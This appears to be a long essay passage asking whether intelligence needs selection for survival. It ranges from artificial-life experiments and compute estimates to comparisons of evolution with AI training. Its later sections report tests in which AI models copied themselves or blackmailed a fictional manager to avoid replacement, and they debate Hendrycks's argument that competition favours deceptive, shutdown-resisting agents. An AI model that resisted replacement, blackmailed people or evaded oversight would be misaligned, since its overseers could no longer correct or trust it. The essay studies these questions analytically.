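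The soup went through about five million programs, on average, before the first self-copier appeared. Drawing completely random strings took 29 million draws. But when Knierim and colleagues drew strings in which about half of the bytes were instructions, they needed only 450,000. This fell to 94,000 when they added to the instructions one byte value that helps a program line up its copy with the original.

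Gradual mutation gave a similar result. When one byte in a hundred changed at each step, mutations drawn from the best of these mixtures needed about 990,000 programs, while mutations that treated all byte values alike needed 440 million. The soup therefore does much better than blind mutation, but worse than mutation designed by someone who knows which bytes are instructions.

### Are mergers the source of intelligence?

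Agüera y Arcas has built a much larger theory on the soup in his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025). He argues that life and intelligence are both forms of computation, and that life becomes more complex when replicators merge. The biologist Lynn Margulis called such mergers symbiogenesis. Plant and animal cells, for example, contain mitochondria, which descend from bacteria that once lived independently.

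Agüera y Arcas starts from an argument that the mathematician John von Neumann made before anyone knew the structure of DNA. To reproduce, a complex organism needs instructions for building itself, something that reads and carries them out, and a way to copy them for its offspring. A machine of this kind meets the requirements for a general-purpose computer, so Agüera y Arcas concludes that living things literally compute.

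In *AI Is Evolving*, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika suggest that molecules then combined into reaction cycles, cycles and membranes into cells, simple cells into complex ones, and complex cells into bodies. In their account, each merger between living partners increased the potential computing power of the whole. Human-level intelligence comes from the combined computation of some 86 billion neurons.

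Reproduction and computing are linked, but the link doesn't bring us close to human-like intelligence, because a computer that can run any program still needs a program that reasons. In 1994, programmers first ran von Neumann's design for a self-copying machine on a real computer. According to Agüera y Arcas's *Is Life a Form of Computation?*, the machine had 6,329 cells and an instruction tape of 145,315 cells, and it took 63 billion time steps to copy itself. It could in principle carry out any computation, but it did nothing except build its copy.

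Part of the theory also depends on a broad use of the word "intelligent". In an essay on the book's argument, Agüera y Arcas describes life itself as intelligent and suggests that even bacteria have a rudimentary experience of their surroundings. Evidence that selection produces intelligence in this broad sense doesn't show when it produces reasoning and speech.

The claim about mergers is easier to test, and Agüera y Arcas co-wrote the paper that tested it. Knierim and colleagues defined a merger as copying a sequence of bytes that no program had copied together before, and cancelled any interaction in which mergers built on one another beyond a set depth. Self-copying programs still appeared, only somewhat more slowly under the tightest limits. Even when the rules forbade copying, so that programs could only raise or lower single bytes, a self-copying program appeared in 40 per cent of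 very long runs.

Blocking mergers did stop self-copying programs from taking over the soup, so mergers seem to matter for how replicators spread but not for how they arise. Knierim and colleagues still believe that combining genes from different sources is powerful in biology, but they don't think the soup is a good model of it. Their result removes a piece of evidence for the theory without refuting it.

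Other evidence suggests that mergers explain only an early part of the evolution of intelligence. Complex cells did come from a merger, and without them there might be no animals. But mushrooms and seaweeds inherited mitochondria from the same merger as we did, and they have no brains. The neurons in a brain all descend from one fertilised egg, not from separate organisms that merged. In the worlds of Bejjani and of Schmidgall and Hays, behaviour improved through mutation alone, with a single parent for each child.

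For the later part, Agüera y Arcas relies on the social brain hypothesis, which he applies to bats, birds and whales as well as primates. The hypothesis does not depend on his theory of computation or mergers, and it does not easily explain octopuses and cuttlefish.

### Hide-and-seek with a reward

The best-known example of agents creating problems for one another did use a reward. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had one to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, boxes and ramps. At each step, hiders earned a point if the seekers could see none of them and lost one otherwise, and seekers earned the opposite. The agents got no reward for touching the objects.

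Over hundreds of millions of games, the hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes. The seekers learned to push ramps against the walls and climb over, so the hiders began locking the ramps in place before the seekers could move. The seekers then used a quirk of the simulation to climb onto a box and ride it across the floor to the shelter. Eventually, the hiders locked everything before building their shelter.

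This behaviour is more impressive than mining. The agents had memory, coordinated with team-mates, and used objects in several steps. They also learned from every game, because the training algorithm used the reward to determine which choices to reinforce. Selection by death gives much less information. An agent that starves has no descendants, but the process doesn't identify which of its thousands of decisions was the mistake.

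The contest still ended after six stages, because the world contained nothing else to use. The researchers also tested how far the skills carried over to five new tasks, such as counting objects and building to a plan. Agents that had played hide-and-seek learned three of the tasks faster than agents that had not. Hundreds of millions of games had therefore produced some general ability, but not much.

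### Signals that evolved

Hiders could cooperate by watching each other, without any signals. Other simulations let agents communicate, and these give the most direct evidence on how language might begin.

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007), Dario Floreano and colleagues evolved small neural networks that controlled simulated robots, which looked for food, avoided poison and could switch on a blue light. Reliable signals readily evolved when the robots in a colony were genetically similar and the researchers selected whole colonies for reproduction. When the robots were unrelated and competed as individuals, they evolved misleading signals, and their colonies did worse. This fits the argument that communication needs shared interests or a way to punish liars.

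Floreano's robot colonies developed several kinds of signal, some more efficient than others. Colonies tended to keep a working system even if another would have been better, because a robot that changed its signal alone would have confused its neighbours. But the researchers scored the robots on how well they found food, and no signal carried more than a simple message about something nearby.

Chris Lu and colleagues came closer to natural selection with *JaxLife* (2024), a world in which agents have to survive among programmable robots. The agents evolved what the researchers call rudimentary communication protocols, as well as simple forms of agriculture and tool use. The experiments had at most 256 agents at a time.

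Signals that combine like words have appeared in systems that got more help from their designers. Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel, in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (2018), trained agents that shared a reward and had to tell one another which agent should do what, and where. The agents came to use separate symbols for actions, places and agents, and to string them together. But the researchers had added a preference for symbols already in common use, which discouraged the agents from inventing a new symbol for every whole message. The agents also learned through training rather than evolution.

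The 25 simulated characters in the virtual town of *Generative Agents* (2023) held conversations, gossiped and invited one another to a party. Each ran on a language model trained on human writing, so we can't learn from them how language could arise without humans.

### Is the limit scale or design?

| Experiment | What people supplied | Scale | What appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidgall and Hays | Copying, bodies, rules for dying | 32 hidden neurons per organism | Tricks for staying alive, skilled play in single games |
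| Bejjani and colleagues | Copying, senses, landscape | Over 60,000 agents | Long foraging trips, predation |
| *Computational Life* | A computer and a language | 64 bytes per program | Self-copying programs |
| OpenAI's hide-and-seek | A reward, memory, movable objects | Two to six players, hundreds of millions of games | Shelters, use of ramps |

None of the worlds without a reward has produced anything close to language or abstract reasoning, and some could not have. An agent without memory can't keep the beginning of a sentence in mind until the end, or learn a word during its life. Bejjani's agents had no memory, not even the short chemical memory that *E. coli* has, so their failure to reason isn't evidence that evolution couldn't produce reasoning in a better-equipped population.

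One explanation is that these worlds are too small. If 60,000 agents each make two million decisions, they make 120 billion in total. The roughly 20 quadrillion ants on Earth, making one decision per second each, would make that many in less than ten microseconds. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (Hannun, 2021) argues that the less a designer builds in, the more computing evolution needs, because most of the computing goes to uninteresting behaviour. It suggests starting from something like the first large multicellular organisms, to avoid repeating the billions of years of evolution before them.

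The experiments suggest that design matters more than scale. In 192 runs by Bejjani and colleagues, giving the world 16 times the area raised the rate at which populations began mining about sixfold, while giving the agents a compass raised it about 35-fold. Larger networks brought no clear benefit in worlds where agents had no use for them. Schmidgall and Hays turned aimless drivers into skilled fighters by adding hunger, without changing the scale.

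Large AI companies could also afford the computing needed for much larger agents. Bejjani's largest runs took 10 to 14 hours on one graphics processor. If every agent had a billion parameters instead of about 22,500, and the computing rose in proportion, the same run would take roughly 600,000 processor-hours, or two and a half days on 10,000 processors. The harder problems are that random mutation would probably need far more generations to improve a billion parameters than 22,500, and that nobody knows what kind of world would make such a large network useful.

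A world whose design rewards larger brains may also have to be large for them to evolve. Bejjani's deepest networks died out in half of the runs on a beach 256 cells wide, but survived in every run on one twice as wide. In *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026), Aaron Walsman, who led the project, says "We don't know yet" whether a virtual octopus or bird would take an enormous world or a small, well-designed one.

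Walsman's team is now working to spread its worlds over many processors, which will test the effect of scale. To test the effect of design, researchers could keep the computing power fixed, give the agents memory and the ability to learn, and add food that is easier to find if agents remember where it was or tell relatives about it. If signals about absent things evolved there but not in a much larger beach world, design would be the more important limit.

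## Evolution compared with the making of AI systems

Nobody knows how rich an artificial world would have to be for reasoning to evolve in it. The AI systems that now reason and hold conversations came from a different process, which people often compare to evolution. They sometimes use the comparison to argue that intelligence can't be so hard to make, and sometimes to warn that machines will become as selfish as animals.

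### From evolution to engineering

From the 1970s onwards, the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that evolution's success should give engineers confidence. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people built aeroplanes, and humans show that intelligence is possible. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers put the argument in two premises. The first is that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, and the second is that if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

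Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two versions of the argument that human-level AI is feasible because evolution produced human intelligence. In the first, the success of a blind process shows that the problem can't be extremely hard, so clever engineers will solve it by some method. In the second, engineers run evolution itself on fast computers until intelligence appears. Both versions work only if evolution wasn't extraordinarily lucky, which is hard to establish because of the observer selection effect. The first also relies on the skill of engineers, for which evolution provides no evidence, and anyone confident enough in that skill doesn't need the evolutionary premise.

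In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes points out that engineers didn't breed flying machines. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds and worked out the rest through theory and testing. Moravec's comparison therefore supports the claim that engineers can build intelligence, but not the claim that they will do it by repeating evolution.

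### What it would take to repeat evolution

Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing it would take to repeat evolution. They counted only nervous systems, since an engineer with an electricity supply doesn't have to reinvent the chemistry of cells. The world has about 10<sup>19</sup> insects. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 100,000, there would be 10<sup>24</sup> insect neurons. Shulman and Bostrom multiplied this by ten to allow for all other animals. Humans hardly affect the total, because before farming there were fewer than ten million people, who had less than a ten-millionth of the world's neurons.

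A very simple simulation of one neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second, a realistic electrical model takes 1.2 million, and the most detailed models take thousands of times more. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that simulating a billion years of nervous systems in one year would take between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> operations per second. A year has about 30 million seconds, so the total is roughly 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>51</sup> operations. The lower figure is optimistic, because even the least demanding simulation they mention, which uses about one operation per neuron per second, would need 10<sup>34</sup> operations per second.

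In 2012 the fastest supercomputer performed 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. At that pace, supercomputers would take about a century to reach 10<sup>31</sup> operations per second, the bottom of the range.

An engineer could avoid much of natural selection's waste. Lethal mutations keep recurring in evolution, and much of selection acts on contests between parasites and immune systems. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether better methods would reduce the computing needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). They also left out the computing needed to simulate the animals' bodies and surroundings. An exact physical simulation of the natural world would take an impossible amount of computing, but they doubted that evolving intelligence would require one.

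Today's AI models take far less computing to train than repeating evolution is estimated to take. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the company's Claude models released that year took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). That is less than a three-trillionth of the lowest estimate for repeating evolution.

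Kaplan's number is for training one model and presumably excludes earlier experiments and failed attempts, while Shulman and Bostrom's covers every animal on Earth for a billion years. Even if the excluded work took a thousand times as much computing as the model itself, the gap would still be a factor of billions. To repeat evolution with the computing used to train a Claude model, engineers would have to reduce the computing required by 12 to 26 orders of magnitude, depending on which end of the range is right.

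### What the models inherited

Much of the gap exists because the models learned from text that people had already written, so they started with the results of human evolution and thousands of years of culture.

A language model begins training by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of text. After each batch of predictions, the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make similar errors smaller. A model that can follow the reasoning in a proof or a detective story can better predict the proof's next line or the story's ending. Developers don't have to design an environment that rewards reasoning, because the text already records people reasoning about a wide range of subjects.

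Shulman and Bostrom's figures can be used to estimate the computing behind the training text. A human brain has nearly 10<sup>11</sup> neurons. At 1,000 operations per neuron per second, the first 30 years of one life take about 10<sup>23</sup> operations, so a thousand such lives take about 10<sup>26</sup>. That is the upper limit on training computation for most Claude models of 2026. The text comes from many millions of writers, each of whom learned from earlier generations and inherited a brain that evolution had shaped.

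Byrnes identifies a related advantage for AI. Early humans faced a "massive chicken-and-egg problem", since sharing ideas was of little use until others were listening, but an AI model's training starts after people have already solved it.

Text does not explain everything the models can do. After a model has learned to predict text, developers use reinforcement learning to reward it for solving problems, writing working code and being helpful. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Kaplan compared models by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly they predict text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5.

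So reward can make models much more capable without making them better at prediction. But these models had already gained knowledge and language from text. Agents that started without either, such as the hide-and-seek players, learned much narrower skills from their rewards.

Chalmers's conclusion has largely come true, but this is little evidence for his premise that evolution finds intelligence easily. Engineers succeeded with training methods that are fairly simple compared with what the models learn, which gives some support to the idea that simple, discoverable methods can produce intelligence. But they trained the models on text written by humans, who had already evolved language. Engineers could have built the same models even if language took extraordinary luck to evolve.

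### Who selects, and what changes

New AI models resemble earlier ones, models differ, and some spread more than others, so AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection in a minimal sense. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue, however, that some processes meet these conditions in a much less typical way than others. They use Godfrey-Smith's framework, which compares evolving populations by features such as how accurate copying is and how much an individual's success depends on its own traits.

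For AI, they consider who does the selecting the most important difference. Nobody chose which early humans would have children, whereas AI companies decide which designs to develop and which models to release or retire. GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4 copying itself and competing with other models. This matters a great deal to the question of whether selection for survival produces intelligence, because the companies selected for intelligence directly.

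Mutations are no more likely to occur when they would help, whereas AI training calculates, for every parameter, whether a small increase or decrease would reduce the model's error. For a model with a billion parameters, this calculation takes only a few times as much computing as running the model on the same text, while testing the parameters one at a time would take a billion runs. Directed changes make learning much faster, which is one reason why the computing needed to repeat evolution is a poor guide to the computing AI needs.

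Engineers also make larger changes with some idea of what will happen. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares three kinds of evolution in AI: Darwinian, Lamarckian and agent-directed. Lamarckian evolution is named after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that animals pass on traits they acquire during life. In agent-directed evolution, the system helps decide how it will change. This kind will become more common as AI models do more of the work of designing their successors.

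Copying is also far more accurate in computers. Boudry and Friederich note that DNA copying makes about one error per 100,000 units before repair, and that the final rate in animals and plants is usually no more than one in ten billion. Computers can copy a model and check that every digit is right. Exact copies don't evolve, so a model that copied itself would stay the same however widely it spread, unless something changed the copies. In AI development, people have mostly made those changes.

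Finally, an AI company can combine ideas from all of its rivals, while a child inherits genes from only two parents. Bacteria also pick up genes from unrelated neighbours, and human cultures borrow from one another, so this difference separates AI from animal evolution more than from evolution in general. Combining ideas speeds up AI progress but has little bearing on whether selection for survival alone would be enough to produce intelligence.

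### Learning in one life and over many

A more important difference is what each generation passes on. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, each with four possibilities, so it can hold at most about 750 megabytes of information. It contains no geometry and no words. The next generation could learn what Newton knew about mathematics only through speech and writing. A trained AI model stores what it has learned in its parameters, which developers can copy in minutes.

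Byrnes uses this difference to dispute the usual comparison between training and evolution. He describes each as an outer process that shapes an inner one. In evolution, natural selection shaped the brain, and in AI, the training algorithm shapes the trained model. The comparison holds fully only if the outer process does most of the design work and the inner one can think without further help from it. Humans meet the second condition, since they can answer questions without evolving further.

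He predicted that AI with general intelligence would not meet all of these conditions. In his view, automatic search is good at designing things that are very complicated but take little compute to run, such as a program that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run, so a search can't try many of them, and they rest on fairly simple principles that people can work out. He therefore expected people to write the learning algorithm themselves. In his preferred comparison, the code that engineers write corresponds to the human genome, training to a lifetime of learning, and the trained model to an adult.

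Byrnes wrote when GPT-3 was a leading model. He conceded that its later layers in some sense use what its earlier layers have learned, but he doubted that such a model could reach general intelligence by itself. He expected that a general system would have to keep learning while it worked on a problem, as people do.

Large language models have since gone further than Byrnes expected. People wrote the models' learning algorithms, as he predicted. But the models' parameters normally stay fixed while they answer, and researchers still struggle to explain how training produced many of their abilities. In those respects the evolutionary comparison fits better than he thought it would.

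Comparing training with a human lifetime has its own problem, because models need far more text than children do. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion words and pieces of words. A child who hears 15,000 words a day will have heard about 100 million by age 18, or 150,000 times fewer. Children also learn from what they see, touch and do, but part of the difference probably comes from evolution, which gave them brains already well suited to learning from people. An AI model starts with random parameters, so its training has to do some of what evolution did for humans as well as what childhood does.

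Comparisons with evolution also affect forecasts of how suddenly AI will improve. Cumulative culture made people vastly more capable in a period too short for much genetic change. Some researchers expect a similar jump in AI, when some process inside a model starts improving the model faster than training can. Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects this inference because the human jump had causes specific to evolution. Natural selection couldn't put a lifetime's knowledge into the genes, so a species that found another way to pass it on gained an enormous advantage. AI training already keeps what the model learns and draws on accumulated human knowledge, so the same cause wouldn't produce a similar jump in AI. AI progress could still speed up for other reasons, such as models doing AI research.

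### Reasoning without a struggle to survive

In November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in his newsletter *AI #196* (2026). The leading models also hold conversations, translate, write programs and follow long instructions on almost any subject. Mowshowitz says they are still remarkably bad at writing. But judged by what they can do, they solve many kinds of new problems, reason abstractly and understand language at about the human level, and in some areas well above it.

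No model had to find food, avoid predators or leave descendants to acquire these abilities. Developers kept the designs that predicted text and solved problems well. Intelligence of this kind therefore doesn't require selection for survival, at least when intelligent beings have already produced the material to learn from. Survivors may still have been necessary for intelligence to arise in the first place, since the people who wrote the text descended from them.

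The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019) that intelligence can exist without a drive to survive. The two occur together in animals because natural selection favoured both. Intelligence is a means of reaching goals, like horns or sharp claws, and doesn't supply the goals. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct.

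Zador and LeCun also doubt that intelligence and the desire to dominate go together in animals. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight one another for mates. Zador and LeCun suggest that the desire to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

Their argument shows that an intelligent system need not want to survive, but it doesn't show that today's systems never act as though they want to. Such behaviour could arise in two ways, the first of which is reasoning. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton says in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) that any sufficiently intelligent agent will realise it has to survive to achieve the goals we give it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replies in the same article that people don't behave this way. Someone who goes to fetch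 a cup of coffee doesn't first try to acquire all the world's resources and make sure nobody can stop them.

Mitchell's example counts against the idea that agents pursue every goal to extremes, but it is weaker evidence against Hinton's point. The person fetching the coffee would still step out of the way of a car. An agent that can plan may protect itself when that is the obvious way to finish a task, even if it doesn't want to survive for its own sake.

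Hinton's evidence is weaker than his argument. He told an audience in 2025 that a chatbot had copied itself to another server because it didn't want to be shut down. Quanta Magazine traces the story to a test by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The researchers had told the chatbot to promote renewable energy "at all cost" and then gave it a company email describing the plan to replace it and how it could copy itself. The chatbot was pursuing the goal it had been given, so the test is poor evidence of an instinct for survival. It does show that a model can take steps to preserve itself in order to achieve another goal.

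A model can also learn self-preserving behavior by imitating human writing, which is full of people who fear death and fictional machines that refuse to be switched off. In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, models from several companies sometimes tried to blackmail a fictional manager to avoid being replaced, even when the replacement didn't threaten any goal in their instructions. The Quanta article concludes that today's systems show no evidence of a will to survive. The tests can't settle whether a model wants anything, but they show that models can behave as though they want to survive when nobody has told them to.

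### Could competition make them selfish?

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that competition will probably give AI systems survival instincts even if they don't start out with them. Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. A male lion that kills another male's cubs isn't malicious, but his genes spread faster than those of a lion that spares them.

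Hendrycks imagines companies that hand over more and more decisions to AI agents to avoid falling behind. One company tells its agents never to break the law, while another tells them not to get caught. The second company's agents have more options, so they do slightly better on average, and other companies copy them. Under the replicator dynamics, a modest advantage in copying can turn a rare type into the majority within dozens of generations, and a generation of software could last minutes.

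Hendrycks notes that natural selection can act on AI agents that don't reproduce as animals do, as long as each new version resembles an earlier one because developers reuse its code, data or methods. He expects agents that deceive people, seek power and resist being switched off to become common in this way.

Boudry and Friederich accept that truly Darwinian competition would have such results, but think AI development is much more like domestication. Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection as fully as wolves do, but people have controlled which dogs breed, and dogs that bit their owners rarely had puppies. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include dog breeding, then draws conclusions that follow only if nobody controls the breeding. Boudry writes in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)* (2026) that companies select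 for friendliness and obedience, sometimes to the point of flattery.

Selective breeding doesn't guarantee safe animals. Some dogs are dangerous because their breeders wanted them to be, and armies may want dangerous AI. People also bred crops for thousands of years without knowing about genes, which is relevant because nobody fully understands how AI models work. Breeding sometimes had bad results, such as new potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous, but breeders could still discard them.

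Competition between companies can also favour safety. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers avoid airlines that crash and governments enforce strict rules. This depends on customers and regulators being able to see the harm. They can easily see an aeroplane crash, but an AI agent that hides how it broke the law may look to them like a very good product. Hendrycks lists both being useful and appearing useful among the traits that would help an AI system spread.

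Boudry and Friederich discuss a similar objection, that a clever, selfish system would pretend to be obedient to pass its developers' tests. They reply that this assumes the system is already selfish, so it can't explain how selfishness arose. That is a fair reply to a claim about the origin of selfishness, but it is little reassurance if selfishness has another source, such as training text. Selection against visible selfishness could then leave hidden selfishness in place.

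Boudry and Friederich's argument holds only as long as people control which systems multiply. They warn that AI systems could "go feral", like domestic animals that escape and breed on their own, if they began to copy themselves without supervision and the copies varied. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, where nobody does. Boudry agrees with them about the danger but argues in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* that it is further off than they suggest. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) answers that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone precautions when the damage could be irreversible. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) adds that regulators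 can't use the distinction until someone works out how to measure when a system has moved from the first kind of scenario to the second.

Even wild AI systems might not evolve blindly. Boudry and Friederich expect very intelligent systems to plan their own changes, and see no reason to think this would favour selfishness. But planning helps only if the goals are right. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* warns that the abilities that make AI systems more powerful may also help them reach the results of a mistaken objective faster, without correcting the objective.

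If wild AI systems did evolve blindly, they might not stay intelligent. They would need computing power to run and copy themselves, and smaller programs need less of it. Spiegelman's RNA and Hintze's language models both lost whatever didn't help them multiply. Wild AI systems would keep their reasoning only if it helped them get computing power or avoid deletion. Evolution in the wild could therefore produce a clever and selfish system or merely a persistent computer virus, depending on which traits the environment favored.

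### Does understanding need something to lose?

Some researchers doubt that AI systems have the kind of intelligence that evolution produced. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, the biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger (2023) argues that true general intelligence requires a living system. An organism constantly makes and repairs itself. A cell, for instance, builds the proteins and membranes it is made of, and these keep the cell going. An organism's basic goal is therefore to keep existing, and nobody had to give it that goal. For Jaeger, even a bacterium swimming towards food acts on its own behalf, whereas a program always acts on behalf of whoever wrote it or uses it.

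Jaeger also says that organisms live in a "large world", where information is scarce and misleading and it is often unclear what the problem is, while programs run in a "small world" of well-defined data. He lists seven features of general intelligence and thinks algorithms can deal with only three: reasoning, problem-solving and learning. The other four are using common sense, setting one's own goals, coping with ambiguity, and creating new ways to represent knowledge.

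In 2019, the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots out of soft, easily damaged materials and making them keep themselves within safe limits, as a body keeps its temperature steady. Events would then be good or bad for the robot itself, and Man and Damasio thought this could give it something like feelings and make its behaviour more intelligent.

In the Quanta article, the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo describes a robot whose skills weaken unless it uses them, but which overheats if it uses them too much. It would have to care about everything it did, and if asked to do a job, it might suggest waiting until tomorrow. What a chatbot says normally has no effect on whether it continues to exist. On this view, caring about anything begins with having to keep oneself going, so self-preservation can't be a subgoal that a clever system works out for itself,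 contrary to Hinton's suggestion.

The usual reply is to judge intelligence by performance. Alan Turing argued in 1950 that we never observe other people's thoughts, and infer that they think from how they behave. It is therefore inconsistent, he argued, to demand more of a machine that behaves the same way. Legg and Hutter likewise define intelligence by how well an agent achieves goals, regardless of what it is made of.

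The reply is strong against Jaeger's list. People give AI models vague and ambiguous requests every day, and the models usually work out what they mean, often using common sense. Jaeger could say that the models only mimic common sense, but if mimicry can handle new cases as well as the real thing, it is hard to say what ability is missing.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is weaker evidence against him than it appears, because mathematics is a small world in his sense. The problem was well defined, and a computer could check the answer. Better tests would be tasks that include working out what the problem is, such as running a business or raising a child.

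Jaeger's argument is strongest on goals. People choose what models are trained for and usually what they work on, and a model loses nothing if it fails. But a system can solve new problems without caring about the answers. Whether it can understand them without caring depends on what "understand" means. The models use words and ideas correctly in new situations, which is one meaning of the word. In another sense, understanding means that things matter to the one who understands. Nobody has shown that anything matters to the models, and performance alone probably can't show it.

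Having something to lose could be at most one requirement for intelligence among others, since on Jaeger's account every bacterium has it. The abilities of AI models suggest that reasoning and using language don't require it. But the models learned both from humans, who do have something to lose, and nobody has yet built a system that acquired them without learning from such creatures.
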